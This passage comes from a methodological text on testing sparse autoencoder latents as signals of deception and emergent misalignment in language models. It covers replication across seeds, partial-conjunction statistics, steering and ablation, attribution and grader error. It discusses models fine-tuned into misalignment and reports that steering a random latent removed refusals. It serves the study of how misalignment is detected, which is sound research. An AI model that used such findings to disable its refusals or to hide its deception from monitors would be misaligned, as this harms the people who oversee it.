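Correcting for multiple tests removes only part of the estimation error, because it does not test whether another random seed would give the same latents. It does not address the other three problems. Null models reveal many mismatches between the quantity measured and the claim made about it. In the random BERT, the uncorrected correlations were an estimation error, and concluding from the probe's success that the network understands sentiment would have been a mismatch. A poor fit reveals misspecification, provided that the researcher reports the fit.

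Non-identifiability is harder to notice because every explanation looks good by itself. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, which were active at very different rates, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7% to 9%. In a real model the true features are unknown, so explained variance could not have shown which SAE was closest to them.

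Causal experiments can have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, A still produces the right output, so A seems to be the whole mechanism. If the researcher sets A to 0 instead, B seems to be the whole mechanism. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because both explanations are equally simple. If a model had two redundant "deception" latents, two research groups could each find a different one and call it the source of the behaviour.

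A different intervention would settle the disagreement, but more data of the same kind would not. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which could not happen if B were the whole mechanism. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out A as the whole mechanism, so only the explanation that includes both remains. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, the redundant routes may depend on context, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate them.

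## Replication across seeds, data and models

A latent can beat both chance and a null model and still be an artifact of one SAE, one set of prompts or one training run. Researchers check for this by repeating the search after changing something. A successful repetition rules out only explanations that depend on what they changed.

### Five things to repeat

| What is new | What usually stays the same | What success supports |
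|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model and the SAE | The latent's link to deception extends beyond the first transcripts |
| SAE training seed | The model and its activations | The latent does not depend on the SAE's random starting point |
| Fine-tuning run | The base model and the dataset | The change in the latent comes from the data, not from one run's randomness |
| Training domain | The base model and the grader | The latent tracks something common to several kinds of harmful training |
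| Model family | The datasets, prompts and grader | The signal is not a peculiarity of one base model |

If ten SAEs trained with different seeds on one deceptive model all contain the same "deception" latent, that is good evidence that the latent is a stable part of how SAEs divide up this model's activations, but no evidence that it would activate in another deceptive model. A monitor needs only one SAE, so if a latent in that SAE separates deceptive from honest answers in ten new models, the monitor works even if an SAE with another seed would have missed the latent.

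The last three rows matter most for the warning claim, where each misaligned model counts as one observation. None of the five rows supports the causal claim unless the researcher also repeats the intervention.

### The arithmetic of passing twice

If 100,000 latents have nothing to do with deception, about 5,000 pass a test at p < 0.05. A second, independent test at the same threshold leaves 250 (100,000 × 0.05²), and a third leaves 12.5 on average. If the researcher also requires the effect to have the same sign each time, 125 remain after the second test and about three after the third.

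Real latents drop out too, but more slowly. If 1,000 of the 100,000 are real and each test has power 0.8, 640 real latents pass two tests and 512 pass three. The share of false positives on the list falls from 86% after one test to 28% after two and 2% after three.

A single test at p < 0.0025 would also leave 250 of the 100,000 unrelated latents, and it is more likely to detect a real difference. Suppose a latent is half a standard deviation more active in deceptive transcripts, and the researcher has 100 transcripts of each kind. One test on all of them at p < 0.0025 finds the latent about 68% of the time, while splitting them in half and requiring p < 0.05 in both halves finds it about 49% of the time. So if chance is the only concern, splitting one dataset is a poor safeguard. A second study is more useful when it changes something that a stricter threshold cannot address, such as how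 the researchers collected the transcripts.

### When the studies share something

Multiplying an unrelated candidate's probabilities of passing each test gives its probability of passing all of them only if the tests are independent. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, note that studies are often positively dependent, especially when they share samples. The probability of passing all the tests is then at least as high as the product and can be much higher.

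Suppose two studies of the same model use 200 transcripts each and have 100 in common. For an unrelated latent, the two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.5, and roughly 930 of the 100,000 latents pass both tests instead of 250. With 160 transcripts in common, the correlation is 0.8 and about 2,200 pass. If all the transcripts are the same, the second test adds no information and 5,000 pass.

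A shared grader causes a different problem, which new prompts do not solve. If the grader tends to score blunt answers as misaligned, a latent for bluntness will correlate with the score in every study that uses this grader. Models fine-tuned from the same base model also share their starting weights, so a latent that responds to a quirk of the prompts in one will usually do so in another. The calculation above does not cover these cases, because the correlations are real but misinterpreted.

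### In how many studies is the effect real?

With several studies, a researcher could require the latent to pass in all of them, but then one weak study would be enough to reject a real latent. If the researcher pools all the p-values instead, one extreme result can be enough to accept a latent. Wang and Owen compare a set of five p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ with a second set, in which one p-value is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the other four are between 0.4 and 0.7. Under two standard pooling methods, the second set counts as stronger evidence, although an error in a single study could have produced it.

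The partial-conjunction hypothesis is a compromise. For *n* studies and a number *r* that the researcher chooses, the null hypothesis is

H₀: the effect is real in at most r − 1 of the n studies

A replication test can use the null hypothesis that the effect is real in fewer than *r* of *n* studies. Rejecting it supports the claim that the effect is real in at least *r* of them. Setting *r* = 1 gives ordinary pooling, and *r* = *n* requires a real effect in every study.

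Benjamini and Heller proposed a test for this in 2008. It ignores the r − 1 smallest p-values, which could all come from the studies with real effects, and pools the rest. If the researcher pools them with a Bonferroni correction, the combined p-value is

(n − r + 1) × p₍ᵣ₎

where p₍ᵣ₎ is the *r*-th smallest. This version is valid even if the studies' chance errors depend on each other. Suppose a latent gets p-values of 0.0001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40 in five fine-tuned models.

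| Claim | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Real in at least 1 | 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 |
| Real in at least 2 | 4 × 0.004 = 0.016 |
| Real in at least 3 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Real in at least 4 | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 |
| Real in all 5 | 0.40 |

At the 5% level, the effect is real in at least three models, although four of the p-values are below 0.05. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) describes attaching such a lower bound to each selected candidate. The bound is a number of studies and does not reflect effect size. Wang and Owen point out that, by this test, four p-values of 0.048 and one of 0.8 are slightly stronger evidence for "at least four" than three p-values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, one of 0.049 and one of 0.8. A researcher should therefore report effect sizes alongside the bound.

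A low count does not refute the original finding either. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) gives the example of a treatment that works in Cleveland but not in Kyoto. Similarly, a latent could track deception in one model family and have no counterpart in another.

When there are thousands of candidates, the researcher also has to correct for their number. With two studies and r = 2, the combined p-value is the larger of the two, and applying Benjamini-Hochberg to these values can be far too strict. *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension* (2012) gives an example with a million gene variants, 200 of which are tested again in a follow-up study. A variant with p = 0.025/1,000,000 in the first study and 0.025/200 in the second passes a Bonferroni correction in both, but the larger p-value, 0.000125, will probably fail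 a correction for a million tests. *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (Bogomolov and Heller, 2015) avoids this problem by selecting promising candidates within each study and testing for replication only those selected in both.

### Finding the same latent in another SAE

These methods assume that the researcher can recognise the same candidate in each study. This is easy if the same SAE is applied to several fine-tuned models, because latent 5,000 is the same direction throughout. But two SAEs trained with different seeds have their latents in unrelated orders, so the researcher has to match the latents.

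Features from two SAEs are usually compared by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two SAEs to test whether unrelated directions could reach this threshold, and no pair did. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, since about half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

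Researchers can match each latent with its nearest counterpart, which may give several latents the same partner. They can also use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. The choice makes little difference in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods and found that the matched sets overlapped by 98%.

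Latents with similar directions can still behave differently. Lim and colleagues therefore compared activations on the same text, and found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched latents but at most 0.03 between a latent and its second-best match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of how ablating them changes the output. Directions can't be meaningfully compared between model families because the activation spaces have different axes, so researchers have to compare what the latents respond to or how they affect the output.

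### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared. In an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other SAEs.

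An accurate label does not mean that a latent will reappear in another SAE. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent assigned as its match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a quite different label.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, published at the ACL conference, are more optimistic. They propose a measure called PW-MCC, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. For two SAEs with *m* latents each, it is

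PW-MCC = (1/m) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|

where aᵢ and b_σ(i) are the decoder directions of a latent and its partner, and the maximum is over all one-to-one assignments σ. For SAEs on Pythia-160M that keep the *k* largest latents (TopK SAEs), it reached about 0.80.

The 0.80 is consistent with the 30% because PW-MCC is an average similarity, not a share of latents. If every latent had a cosine of 0.65 with its partner, PW-MCC would be 0.65, but no latent would pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 reflects careful tuning rather than a typical SAE.

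The latents that were active least often were less stable than average, with a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active most often. This matters for misalignment because a "deception" latent that is rarely active in ordinary text would probably be among the less stable ones.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make latents more reproducible by penalizing the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Much of this increase came from a drop in the number of live latents, which fell from 16,384 to 1,699 at k = 40. The number that met the criterion rose only from at most about 330 to about 600.

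Jedryszek and Crook also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But they steered only latents for which a language model could write a valid label, and these were all 300 in the ordinary SAE but 185 of 300 in the penalised one. If the other 115 count as failures, the 13.0% becomes 8.0%. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable number of latents, and that a smaller SAE without the penalty might learn similar ones.

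| Study | Model and SAE | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder match, two seeds | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Average cosine after matching | 0.80 |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 latents | Encoder and decoder match, three seeds | Under 2%, or 35% with the penalty |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other seeds | 52% |
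| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, k = 64 | Decoder match in both other seeds | 64% |

The criteria explain only part of the spread. Jedryszek and Crook, like Lim and colleagues, used TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's latents passed even the looser test on decoder directions alone. When Lim and colleagues raised k from 64 to 256, their figure fell from 64% to 3.4%. So a stability figure depends on the training recipe as much as on the model.

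Researchers also disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with the older penalty on activation size more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found this. At similar sparsity, 81% of latents were stable with the penalty and 52% with TopK, although the TopK SAE reconstructed the activations better. Differences in tuning and in how stability was measured may explain the disagreement, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle it.

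Researchers who have only one SAE can estimate which latents would reappear in another run. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run, and it distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.87. The most predictive statistic was how close a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, contrary to what the researchers had expected. On GPT-2 small, the same classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77 when they rescaled the statistics for the new model and 0.41 when they did not.

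### Should researchers discard what does not replicate?

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence on this rule. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Much of what they found supports the rule. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Of the labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply but automatic labels could still score well, so checking stability across seeds detects a failure that label scores can miss.

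However, next-token loss is an average over ordinary text. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 can hardly change this average, even if it determines whether the model lies. Rare latents are also less stable, so the rule discards the kind of candidate that a search for misalignment is likely to produce. Song and colleagues warn that consistency measures may lead researchers to overlook rare but important features.

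Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupy similar regions of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. They reproduced this with artificial 32-dimensional data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many pairs of directions can describe the same plane and different SAEs learned different pairs.

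Suppose a model represents lying and concealment in such a plane. One SAE's latent might point towards lying, and another's might point 46 degrees away, between lying and concealment. Their cosine is 0.69, so neither counts as replicated, and a researcher who discards both loses a region that every SAE has found. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results demonstrate a possible mechanism, but they don't claim that it produces every unstable latent. The region they measured in GPT-2 also has many more dimensions than a plane.

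Having more latents than it needs can also make an SAE unstable across seeds. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features, the latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but latents from different seeds matched each other at only 0.77. Different runs had learned different, equally good versions of the same features.

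A better rule is to discard a latent if its link to deception fails on new transcripts, but only weaken the claim if the latent fails to reappear in a second SAE trained with a different seed. In the second case, the researcher can check whether a few latents in the second SAE together predict when the original is active. The number must be small, and random directions must do worse, because thousands of latents can reconstruct almost any direction. If the check succeeds, the evidence supports a claim about a region of activation space instead of a single latent.

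Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make a stronger claim in *PHYSSAE* about networks that solve physics equations. Only 1% to 2% of their latents matched across seeds, but they say the effects of ablation were stable. Their evidence is weak because it comes from different seeds of the physics network rather than of the SAE. They also say the standard deviations are below 0.05 for four of six equations, but the table they cite lists values from 0.11 to 0.33.

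### An artefact that replicates perfectly

A candidate can also replicate in every run and still track something other than misalignment. Suppose researchers fine-tune some models on harmful advice about medicine, law and finance written by a language model, and others on harmless advice taken from textbooks. The generated advice is breezy and the textbooks are dry. Fine-tuning on the harmful advice also teaches the breezy tone, so a latent for that tone becomes more active in every misaligned model and in none of the harmless ones.

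This latent would replicate across new prompts, SAE seeds and fine-tuning runs. It would also replicate across domains, because the same generator wrote all the harmful advice, and across model families if the researchers reused the datasets. The partial-conjunction test would correctly show an effect in every study, but it would be a mistake to call it an effect of misalignment. To check whether the latent follows tone or harmfulness, the researchers could fine-tune one model on harmless advice in the breezy tone and another on harmful advice in the dry tone. Running more seeds on the original datasets would not separate the two.

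Shared training conditions can also inflate the agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its open collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect the shared seed partly explains another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of these models. Paulo and Belrose trained all their own SAEs on the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues. Lim and colleagues think the shared order makes latents easier to match, but they did not test whether the same latents would reappear with the data in a different order.

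## Tests by intervention

A latent for breezy tone could pass every replication test because it accompanies misalignment, even if it doesn't cause it. A researcher can check for causation by steering an aligned model along the latent. If the answers become chattier but no more harmful, the latent doesn't cause misalignment.

An internal value can predict a system's output perfectly without affecting it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a system that has two internal values, which are always equal, and outputs the second. A probe on the first value predicts the output perfectly, but changing that value alone does nothing because the output depends only on the second. The probe therefore wrongly implies that raising the first value by 1 would raise the output by 1.

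Tiwari and colleagues found something similar with a truthfulness probe. Of the 100 latents most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though chance alone would predict 0.6. Ablating latents found only in the probe's top 100 shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating latents found in both groups, but it changed fewer of the model's answers.

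### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering tests whether a latent is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that activating it produces the behaviour in a model that would not otherwise show it. Ablation tests whether the latent is necessary, meaning that the behaviour stops when the latent is removed. A latent can pass either test and fail the other. If a model can deceive through either of two latents, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A latent that helps the model write grammatical sentences may be necessary for a written lie, but steering with it will not make an honest model lie.

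Researchers often steer a misaligned model away from a latent and treat the result as a test of whether the latent is necessary for the misalignment. Ablation removes only activation that is present, whereas steering subtracts a fixed multiple of the latent's direction even where the latent is inactive. Steering can therefore suppress misalignment that the latent did not contribute to.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. Adding some of them back made misaligned models behave well again, but subtracting many of the same latents from the original model produced little misalignment. Adding the strongest, the "assistant persona" latent, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

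OpenAI interprets these latents as protective, in contrast to the persona latents that drive misalignment. This interpretation fits the assistant latent, which also kept incoherent answers below 1%. It is less convincing for the others, all of which made the models more incoherent. One of the ten strongest latents responds to sad news, and it may suppress malicious answers by pushing the model towards a different kind of text.

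### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Ablating each of 2.1 million latents separately would take 2.1 million extra model runs per answer. Attribution estimates the effects of all these ablations from a single forward and backward pass.

Let *a* be the activations at one token, *d* the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and *ā* the average activations over many prompts. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. To ablate the latent, the researcher replaces the component of *a* along *d* with its average value:

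a′ = a − [(a − ā)·d] d

For a small change in activations, the change in loss is approximately the gradient *g* of the loss multiplied by that change:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ g·(a′ − a) = −(g·d) × [(a − ā)·d]

The first factor measures how strongly the loss depends on this direction, and the second measures how far the activations are above average along it. If g·d is −0.2 and the activations are 2.5 above average, ablation should raise the loss by about 0.5. The answer would then be about 39% less likely, since e^−0.5 is 0.61.

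In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use this formula and distinguish it from ranking latents by the gradient alone. A latent with a large gradient could produce an answer if somebody activated it. Attribution also requires the latent to be active, so it identifies latents that probably contributed to the answer. The researchers therefore recommend calculating attribution on answers the model itself wrote.

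The same distinction may reconcile two findings about probes. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, close alignment with the probe poorly predicted which latents mattered under ablation. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents similar to a probe's direction tend to be comparably effective for steering. Steering adds a direction whether or not the latent is active, while ablating an inactive latent does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by both alignment and activation, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for latents chosen by alignment alone.

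### Predictions from probes and gradients

Guo and colleagues tested how well probes and gradients predict the effects of interventions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them.

They predicted in two ways how ablating each selected latent would change the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient prediction was the latent's attribution. The probe prediction was a regression slope, fitted across prompts, multiplied by the change ablation would cause in the latent's score at the last token. They then ran the ablations for about 43,000 prompt-latent pairs.

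| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

The probe's score of 17% to 35%, which is worse than a coin toss, exaggerates its weakness because the study counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. This probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero. These cases mostly disappeared when Guo and colleagues used probes that averaged over all prompt positions. The new predictions still had the opposite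 sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the probe, and they were typically several times too large.

When latents were steered by very small steps, attribution predicted the direction of the effect for all 380 latents tested. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the agreement mainly confirms that the gradient was correct. A more useful test is whether attribution can pick the latent with the largest steering effect from a shortlist. It succeeded in all 28 shortlists when the step was one standard deviation of the latent's score, but in only 16 when the step was as large as the latent's maximum activation. At five times the maximum activation, it succeeded in five, while random guessing would succeed in about three.

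Guo and colleagues also ablated sets of up to ten latents on prompts they had not used to choose the sets. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 comparisons. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of 28 comparisons, but the average advantage was not statistically clear. FDFI scores latents by how much they help predict the output, while allowing for correlations among them. The researchers designed these comparisons after seeing their main results. The comparisons also favour attribution, because it selects latents for a large effect on the answer's probability, which is what the comparisons measure.

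### What correlations leave open

A better statistical method might not fix the probe's predictions, because the prompts may not contain the information it needs. Guo and colleagues prove this by showing that the same observations are compatible with many different effects, which they call a non-identification result.

Suppose two prompts produce activations x₁ and x₂, and the model's output is F(x). Let *v* be a direction perpendicular to x₁ − x₂. For any number *t*, there is another possible output function

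F_t(x) = F(x) + t v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero at both x₁ and x₂, so F and F_t give identical outputs on the two prompts. Every correlation, probe and significance test calculated from these prompts is the same for both. But if the researcher steers by a distance ε along *v*, the effect under F_t differs from the effect under F by εt. Since *t* can be any number, the observations are compatible with any steering effect, positive or negative.

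With more prompts, *v* must be perpendicular to every difference between their activations. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven that shared the same task, answer and length. Activations have at least 768 dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions in which the prompts differed. With tens of thousands of varied prompts, the activations could vary in every dimension, and this proof would no longer apply. A probe could still be wrong because it divides credit among correlated latents or because the output does not change linearly.

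Besides correlations, the researcher can use the model's gradient at each prompt, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in any direction, including directions in which the prompts never differ.

### Attribution in misaligned models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of the model's answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they subtracted its attribution for the acceptable answer from its attribution for the misaligned one, then averaged the differences over the pairs. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the subtraction removes much of what they share, such as the topic.

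They compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference, Wang and colleagues' method of comparing a misaligned model with an aligned one. They steered the misaligned model away from each latent and an aligned model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the attribution latents changed the rate of misalignment, and the average change was larger. Using 148 pairs of answers, they found the same in a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

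Attribution therefore seems to produce a better shortlist for steering. It also doesn't need a second model for the selection, but the model must show the behaviour often enough to provide pairs. The steering used newly generated answers, so the comparison does not simply reuse the data used to select the latents.

The charts include a grey band for the "typical range" of effects from steering random latents, but the study doesn't define "typical", so the number of latents outside the band is hard to interpret. If the band covers 95% of random latents, for example, about five of every 100 unrelated latents would fall outside it by chance.

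The same latent had the highest attribution in both models. Steering with it also produced the largest increases in both behaviours, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable validation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it is associated with words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme rhetoric. An effect this large is unlikely to be chance, but the latent may represent an exaggerated style that makes many kinds of bad answer more likely. It would then cause both behaviours without representing either one.

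### Searching for the best steering strength

Steering tests usually involve an easily overlooked search over steering strengths. Researchers rarely know in advance how strongly to steer, so they try several strengths and report the one with the clearest effect. Each strength they try adds another chance of a false positive. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used eight non-zero strengths from 0.25 to 20. There is a reason to test a wide range, since between 2.7% and 46% of the latents, depending on the model and layer, did not respond even at the highest strength.

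Suppose a grader scores 5% of a model's answers as misaligned, and steering a latent has no effect on this rate. A researcher generates 100 new answers at each of eight steering strengths. The highest of the eight measured rates will be 8.3% on average. If the researcher tests each strength at p < 0.05, there is a 34% chance that at least one result is statistically significant.

The bias grows when the researcher also searches over latents. Among 1,000 latents with no effect, the highest score at a single strength would average about 13%. With eight strengths for each latent, it would average about 15%, or three times the true rate. Trying the negative of each strength as well would double the number of scores. Researchers may be tempted to do this because steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work by Tan and colleagues that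 found this for some steering vectors.

Random latents, like any null model, need the same search as the candidate. Suppose a researcher reports the best of eight steering strengths for the candidate but steers the random latents at one fixed strength. A useless candidate will then average 8.3% and the random latents 5%. The difference disappears if the researcher also reports the best of eight strengths for each random latent.

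Random latents can also have large real effects. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random latent reduced refusals to nearly zero on safe and unsafe prompts alike. A researcher who tested only a "jailbreak" latent, and only on unsafe prompts, could see the same drop and conclude that the latent controls refusal.

Researchers can also limit the bias by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another, or by choosing the strength using a criterion other than the effect. Wang and colleagues did the latter, using the strongest setting that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This second method still needs the comparison with random latents.

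Researchers running ablation studies similarly have to choose how many latents to remove. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 27% of answers by ablating 54 latents, but only 13% by ablating 16. When they repeated the experiment five times with 23 latents, ablation flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1%. The order was the same each time, but the advantage over the probe-aligned latents was much smaller than the original figures of 27% and 6% suggest.

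### Unnatural activations and incoherent answers

Steering can push a model's activations to values that no ordinary prompt would produce, so the result may differ from what the latent does normally. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, steering latents selected by FDFI at five times their maximum activation changed the first word or word fragment of the answer in 30% to 68% of cases. At that strength, most effects differed from the gradient prediction by more than half the predicted amount.

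Comparing the steering strength with the latent's natural range helps in interpreting the result. If misalignment appears only at ten times the highest activation seen in real transcripts, the experiment shows that the direction can disrupt the model but provides little evidence about how misalignment arises in practice.

Ablation can create unnatural states too, especially if the researcher sets a latent to zero when it is normally active on every prompt. Replacing its value with an average is usually milder. Tiwari and colleagues measured the size of their intervention and found that ablating the latents on both lists removed only 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average.

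The model also still answered "True" or "False" every time. This rules out gibberish but not other damage, because a model that had lost all its knowledge and always answered "False" would pass the same check. For open-ended answers, researchers usually have a language model score coherence, which introduces another source of error.

### Errors by the grader

Even a fairly accurate grader can create a false effect if it makes more mistakes on steered answers than on ordinary ones. Suppose it wrongly scores 1% of clear, harmless answers as misaligned, but 20% of rambling ones. If steering makes a quarter of the answers ramble, the misalignment score rises from 1% to nearly 6%, although no answer has become malicious.

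Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they fine-tuned models on data written by people. Misalignment scores correlated strongly with incoherence, and some answers marked as misaligned were borderline incoherent. One model, trained on harmless Python code, scored 2% for misalignment and 8% for incoherence. One of its flagged answers suggested politely asking a neighbour to keep off the lawn, then putting up a sign, then urinating on the lawn to assert dominance, which is odd but isn't good evidence of a malicious model.

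For each model they called misaligned, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers and confirmed that most were scored correctly. Steering experiments need the same check, because a grader that works on ordinary answers may fail on steered ones. The check would be particularly useful for the "provocative" latent, since a grader could mistake furious language for harmful intent. The researcher could also steer with random latents until the answers are as incoherent as the candidate's. If those answers score just as high for misalignment, the candidate's effect probably comes from damaged output.

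### Causes that a single ablation misses

The errors described so far mostly make an irrelevant latent look important. Ablation can also make a real cause look irrelevant when latents are redundant, and attribution can make this error worse.

Suppose two latents, A and B, each have a value of 4, and the probability of a deceptive answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + B))

With latents A and B both active, P is 99.97%. Setting A to zero lowers P only to 98.2%, because B still has a value of 4. Setting both to zero lowers it to 50%. Gradient attribution does even worse than ablating A alone. It predicts that removing A will lower P by only 0.13 percentage points, when the actual fall is 1.8, because the curve is almost flat when both latents are active.

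*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to detect such errors. The method calculates how much the gradient changes along the intervention, which gives a second-order correction to the estimate. The size of this correction divided by the size of the original estimate is a reliability score. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 or higher means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example the score is about 2, so the researcher would know to run the ablation or calculate a better estimate.

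The correction takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. In the example, it raises the predicted fall to only 0.4 points, so one correction is not always enough. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the intervention into small steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They developed the method for components such as attention heads and neurons. They say that an SAE's encoder may add errors they have not measured.

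Even a perfect estimate for A would not show that ablating A and B together reduces P to 50%. The researcher has to ablate both at once to find that out, but testing every pair among 1,000 latents would take 499,500 ablations and a correction for that many tests.

In larger groups of latents, effects can cancel. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the share of flipped answers rose until the set contained about 96 latents and then fell, because later additions pushed the answer the other way. Adding up the latents' individual attributions does not reliably predict the group's effect. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues' gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten latents would make Gemma 2 9B more likely to answer "Italian", but both ablations made it less likely. The predictions for the single latents they checked on that prompt were close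 to the measured effects.

A failed ablation is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. If the "deception" latent predicts lies well but ablating it changes nothing, the researcher can conclude that the model can lie without the latent, but not that the latent has no role in the intact model. The sequential ablation tests described earlier can reduce the number of prompts needed, but running more prompts will not reveal a backup that takes over when the latent is ablated.

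## Filters and inclusion rules fixed in advance

The more candidates researchers test, the more evidence each one needs, so they usually discard most candidates before testing. They might drop every latent that is rarely active, or keep only those with labels about lying. Filtering can help them find more real latents, but a bad filter produces false positives that no later correction removes.

### What a filter gains

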